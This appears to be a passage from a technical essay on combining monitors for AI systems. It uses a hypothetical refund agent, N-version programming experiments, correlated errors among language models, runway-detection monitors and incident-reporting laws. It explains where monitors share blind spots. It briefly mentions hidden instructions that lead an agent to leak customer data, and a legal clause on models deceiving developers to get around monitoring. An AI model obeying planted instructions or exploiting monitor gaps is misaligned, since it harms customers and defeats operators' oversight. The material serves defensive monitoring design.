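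A third rule uses the input monitor only to decide how closely to check a refund later. Suppose the ledger check has a stricter setting, which also flags small differences and incomplete scans. This setting catches 95% of mistakes but flags 10% of correct refunds, so using it on every refund would produce 99 false alarms a day. The retailer uses it only for refunds whose requests triggered the input monitor, and uses the ordinary setting for the rest.

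| Rule | Mistakes caught, of 10 a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger check alone | 8.0 | 19.8 | 29% |
| Either monitor | 9.4 | 68.3 | 12% |
| Both monitors | 5.6 | 1.0 | 85% |
| Input alarm triggers a stricter ledger check | 9.1 | 23.8 | 28% |

Compared with the ledger check alone, the third rule catches about one more mistake a day and raises four more false alarms. Acting on either alarm catches only slightly more mistakes than the third rule and raises 45 more false alarms. Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers save computation in a similar way, but they don't recheck exchanges that the first monitor passes, so they can't correct its misses.

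The rules also differ in timing, because requiring both alarms means waiting for the later one. If the agent paid customers instantly, requiring both would stop no mistakes, but acting on either alarm would still stop the seven a day that the input monitor catches.

### When both monitors miss the same mistakes

Of the ten mistakes made each day, the input monitor misses three and the ledger check misses two. If the input monitor always misses those two as well, acting on either alarm catches eight mistakes, or 80%. The ledger check catches the same eight by itself, so the input monitor adds only false alarms.

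False alarms can overlap too. When a school returns 40 kettles, the unusual request may set off the input monitor, and the ledger check may also raise an alarm if the warehouse takes days to count them. If every false alarm from the ledger check coincided with one from the input monitor, and the misses also overlapped fully, requiring both alarms would produce 19.8 false alarms a day instead of one, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 85% to 26%.

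Engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run side by side and the majority decides the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted program.

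Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine also failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

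About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true when the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees. At least two programmers checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

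Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless. Their experiment covered a single small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused some of them of misrepresenting the work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems whose failures must be extremely rare.

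The retailer's mistakes are common enough to test whether the two monitors miss the same ones. Auditors could check 3,000 refunds that neither monitor flagged. They would expect to find about two mistakes if the misses are independent, and six or seven if they overlap fully. At 100 audits a day, this would take a month, and the result could still be unclear because the expected counts are so small.

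### Language models that share mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in the method, because language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program. But language models share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models the same legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

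*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and warns that an AI overseer may share the blind spots of the model it oversees.

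These studies tested answers and forecasts, not monitors, so they give a reason to measure the overlap but don't show how large it is for any particular pair of monitors. Giving a monitor different information is probably a better way to reduce overlap than giving it a different model. The ledger check can catch the kettle overpayment because it uses the warehouse's scan, which neither the agent nor the input monitor has received.

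### Three monitors on a landing system

In their runway-detection experiment, Dario and colleagues added an OMS monitor to the position rules and the OOD check described earlier, and rejected an image if any of the three raised an alarm. The OMS monitor checks whether the activations in the model's last layer before the output resemble those from correct detections in training.

The researchers used three measures, each a share of *all* images:

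- *Safety gain* is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitors reject.
- *Residual hazard* is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitors accept.
- *Availability cost* is the share that the model gets right and the monitors reject.

For the refund agent, acting whenever either alarm fires gives a safety gain of 0.94%, a residual hazard of 0.06% and an availability cost of 6.8%.

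The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. An image counted as an error if the model's outline of the runway was only roughly right. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
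| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Position and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of images. Much of the improvement came from accepting fewer images, since rejecting the same number at random would have cut undetected errors to about 12%. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted.

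Dario and colleagues point out that the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random would have gains that add up in much the same way. On these images, only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance.

The OOD monitor was useful when the researchers added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. The position monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same.

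| Change to the images | Model wrong | Caught by OOD | Right but rejected by OOD | Caught by OMS | Right but rejected by OMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

With heavy noise, the OOD monitor rejected every image, which was sensible because the model got most of them wrong. With light noise, it also rejected nearly every image, although the model was right on about two-thirds of them. It barely responded to medium frosted-glass blur, which nearly doubled the model's errors. The OMS monitor caught few errors under any of these conditions, probably because the changes that disrupted the model also disrupted the activations the monitor uses. Dario and colleagues therefore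 recommend rejecting clearly abnormal images first and using the OMS monitor for the less obvious cases. They accept a high rejection rate for rare conditions but consider overall availability still too low for safety-critical use.

The experiment tests only part of the question, because all three monitors sit at or inside the model and none checks whether the aircraft is still on a safe path. A wrong prediction on one image may do no harm if the next is right. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that a single wrong prediction can't directly cause a disaster in a system designed so that no one fault is enough. Errors that persist are more dangerous, because they leave more time for another part to fail. Kaakai and Raffi propose monitoring the recent past and near future as well as the present, but have published results only for simple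 checks on single images.

### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

Another way to combine the two kinds is to include evidence of unfamiliarity in the calculation of consequences. A safety filter has to predict where each action leads, and for a robot with cameras it often uses a *world model*, which has learned from recordings how actions change what the robot sees. Its predictions can be badly wrong in situations that the recordings don't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a car drove towards a forbidden area that it never entered in the training data. The world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the car to continue.

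Their remedy is to count unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several small models to predict the result of each action and measure how much the predictions disagree. If this uncertainty is $u$ and the highest acceptable level is $\epsilon$, the filter uses the margin

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary margin from known failures and $\kappa$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. Suppose $\ell$ is 2, $\epsilon$ is 1, $u$ is 1.5 and $\kappa$ is 1. The new margin is the smaller of 2 and −0.5, so the situation counts as a failure even though the world model predicts that it is safe. The filter then computes the safety value as usual, so it also avoids situations from which the robot could no longer get back to familiar ones.

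The method sets the threshold $\epsilon$ with *conformal prediction*, using recorded runs that the models did not train on. For each run, it finds a level of uncertainty that only a small share of the steps exceed. With 99 runs and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these levels. At least 95% of new runs of the same kind should then stay below it. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs but does not cover how many dangerous situations the filter will recognise. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states at the calculated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%.

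The main simulated test had a robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter counted as failure | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
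| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

Adding unfamiliar situations to the known failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%. But the share of safe successes rose by only four percentage points because more runs ended without a result. The filter also replaced five times as many actions. Another version used a measure of uncertainty that included ordinary randomness. It failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished and succeeded less often than the robot did with no filter.

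Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the fallback. A robot holding a block can pause safely, but an aircraft in flight can't. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar situation, and the world model can still be wrong about familiar situations.

The retailer's gift cards raise the same problem. A filter that predicts losses from past refunds has no records of gift cards, so a low predicted loss is unreliable and the filter should send the request to a clerk. It should do this whenever a request is unfamiliar to the filter, even if the agent often handled similar requests in training.

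### Choosing monitors for each harm

These results suggest starting from the harms rather than the available monitors. The retailer would list what could go wrong, including harms it cannot yet measure, and estimate the last moment someone could prevent each one.

| Harm | Last chance to prevent it | Useful evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the agent send out customer data | Before the tool call runs | Input monitor, probe, check on the proposed call | Block the call and tell a clerk |
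| Overpaid refund | 24 hours after booking | Ledger check, with the input monitor's result | Hold the payment |
| Honest customer refused | Before the customer gives up | Review of refusals and conversations | Call the customer back |
| Outdated returns policy | Before the next wrong decision | Notice of the policy change, same-day audits | Correct the agent's instructions |

The list immediately reveals that the ledger check, the retailer's best monitor, covers only one of these harms.

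The next step is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a mistake would cost $L$ pounds and a response that prevents it costs $c$. If the probability of a mistake is $p$, the response is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an overpayment costs the retailer 50 pounds on average, and holding a payment for a clerk to check costs 5 pounds. The retailer should hold a payment if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If the monitors err independently, the chances of a mistake are as follows.

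| Input monitor | Ledger check | Refunds a day | Mistakes among them | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 6.6 | 5.6 | 85% |
| No alarm | Alarm | 21.2 | 2.4 | 11% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 49.9 | 1.4 | 2.8% |
| No alarm | No alarm | 922.3 | 0.6 | 0.07% |

A ledger alarm is just enough to justify holding a payment, but an input alarm alone is not, because the expected loss is then only 1.40 pounds. An input alarm does easily justify running the stricter ledger check if that check costs 20 pence. Without any alarm, the expected loss is about three pence, so even the stricter check isn't worth its cost. Comparing the costs therefore leads to the third rule again.

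The clerks can also use the table to decide which alarms to check first. If they can check 15 a day, they should start with the refunds that triggered both monitors, then move on to those that triggered only the ledger check. They would find about 6.5 mistakes a day, compared with fewer than two if they took alarms from either monitor in random order. A team can therefore use agreement between monitors to set priorities without ignoring the alarms that only one of them raises.

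The same formula justifies acting on weak evidence when the harm is severe and irreversible. If obeying hidden instructions could cost the retailer a million pounds, a 0.1% chance justifies a response costing up to 1,000 pounds. An input monitor should be able to block an action in such cases, since no later check could reverse the damage. The function-oriented procedures in NUREG-0899 made a similar exception, letting operators respond directly to an event that was obvious or urgent.

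### Learning from confirmed outcomes

The chances in that table soon go out of date, because customers, products and the agent all change. When the retailer learns the true outcomes, it can use them to adjust its upstream monitors. Kaakai and Raffi's design includes a separate offline monitor, which analyses stored data and can adjust the live monitor's settings.

The ledger check is the simplest source of outcomes, but in a month it catches only 240 of the agent's 300 mistakes and passes the other 60 as correct. If the retailer trains its probe on those results alone, the probe will learn to treat the 60 missed mistakes as normal. It will then tend to miss whatever the ledger check misses, and that overlap makes a second monitor useless.

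Random audits avoid this because they include refunds that no monitor flagged. But they find mistakes slowly, only about one a day from 100 audits. The retailer can also audit flagged refunds to find more mistakes, as long as it records how it chose each case and corrects for that when it estimates rates.

### The case against another monitor

Suppose the retailer acts on either alarm and adds a third monitor, with a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The first two already catch 9.4 of the ten daily mistakes. Even if its misses are independent of theirs, the third monitor catches only another 0.3 a day and raises about 28 more false alarms, or roughly 92 for each additional mistake caught. At five pounds per false alarm, the retailer spends 460 pounds to prevent a 50-pound loss.

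A monitor can also introduce new failures. If the input monitor crashes, it may block every refund or let every refund through unchecked. Knight and Leveson note that adding spare components can make even hardware less reliable, because there are more parts to fail. Under the principles that Kaakai and Raffi collected from French industry, a monitor must not endanger the system it monitors or have any dangerous failure in common with it, and the monitor's sophistication should match how critical the system is.

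Combining monitors can also make people less careful about the system being monitored. Some supporters of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable because a vote among the versions would correct its errors, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. A retailer with three monitors may likewise be tempted to test its agent less, although the monitors might all miss the same mistakes.

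The retailer can test how much each monitor adds by counting the mistakes that only that monitor catches. If the monitors' errors are independent, that count is 1.4 a day for the input monitor and 2.4 for the ledger check. If the input monitor's count stayed at zero for months, the retailer could safely stop using it for overpayments. It might still need it for hidden instructions, where the ledger check doesn't help. For the same reason, a mediocre monitor for a harm that nothing else covers, such as refusing honest customers, may be more useful than an excellent third check on overpayments.

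### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this work. Under *Article 72* of the EU AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, in proportion to the risk. *Article 73* requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

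According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models, with a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

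California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Both laws require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting an incident as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

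Most of these reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred, but the two state laws also cover some deception by models before any harm. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reportable incident in New York includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. California's SB 53 contains the same clause. A developer could therefore have to report evidence from an internal-state monitor before anyone has been hurt.
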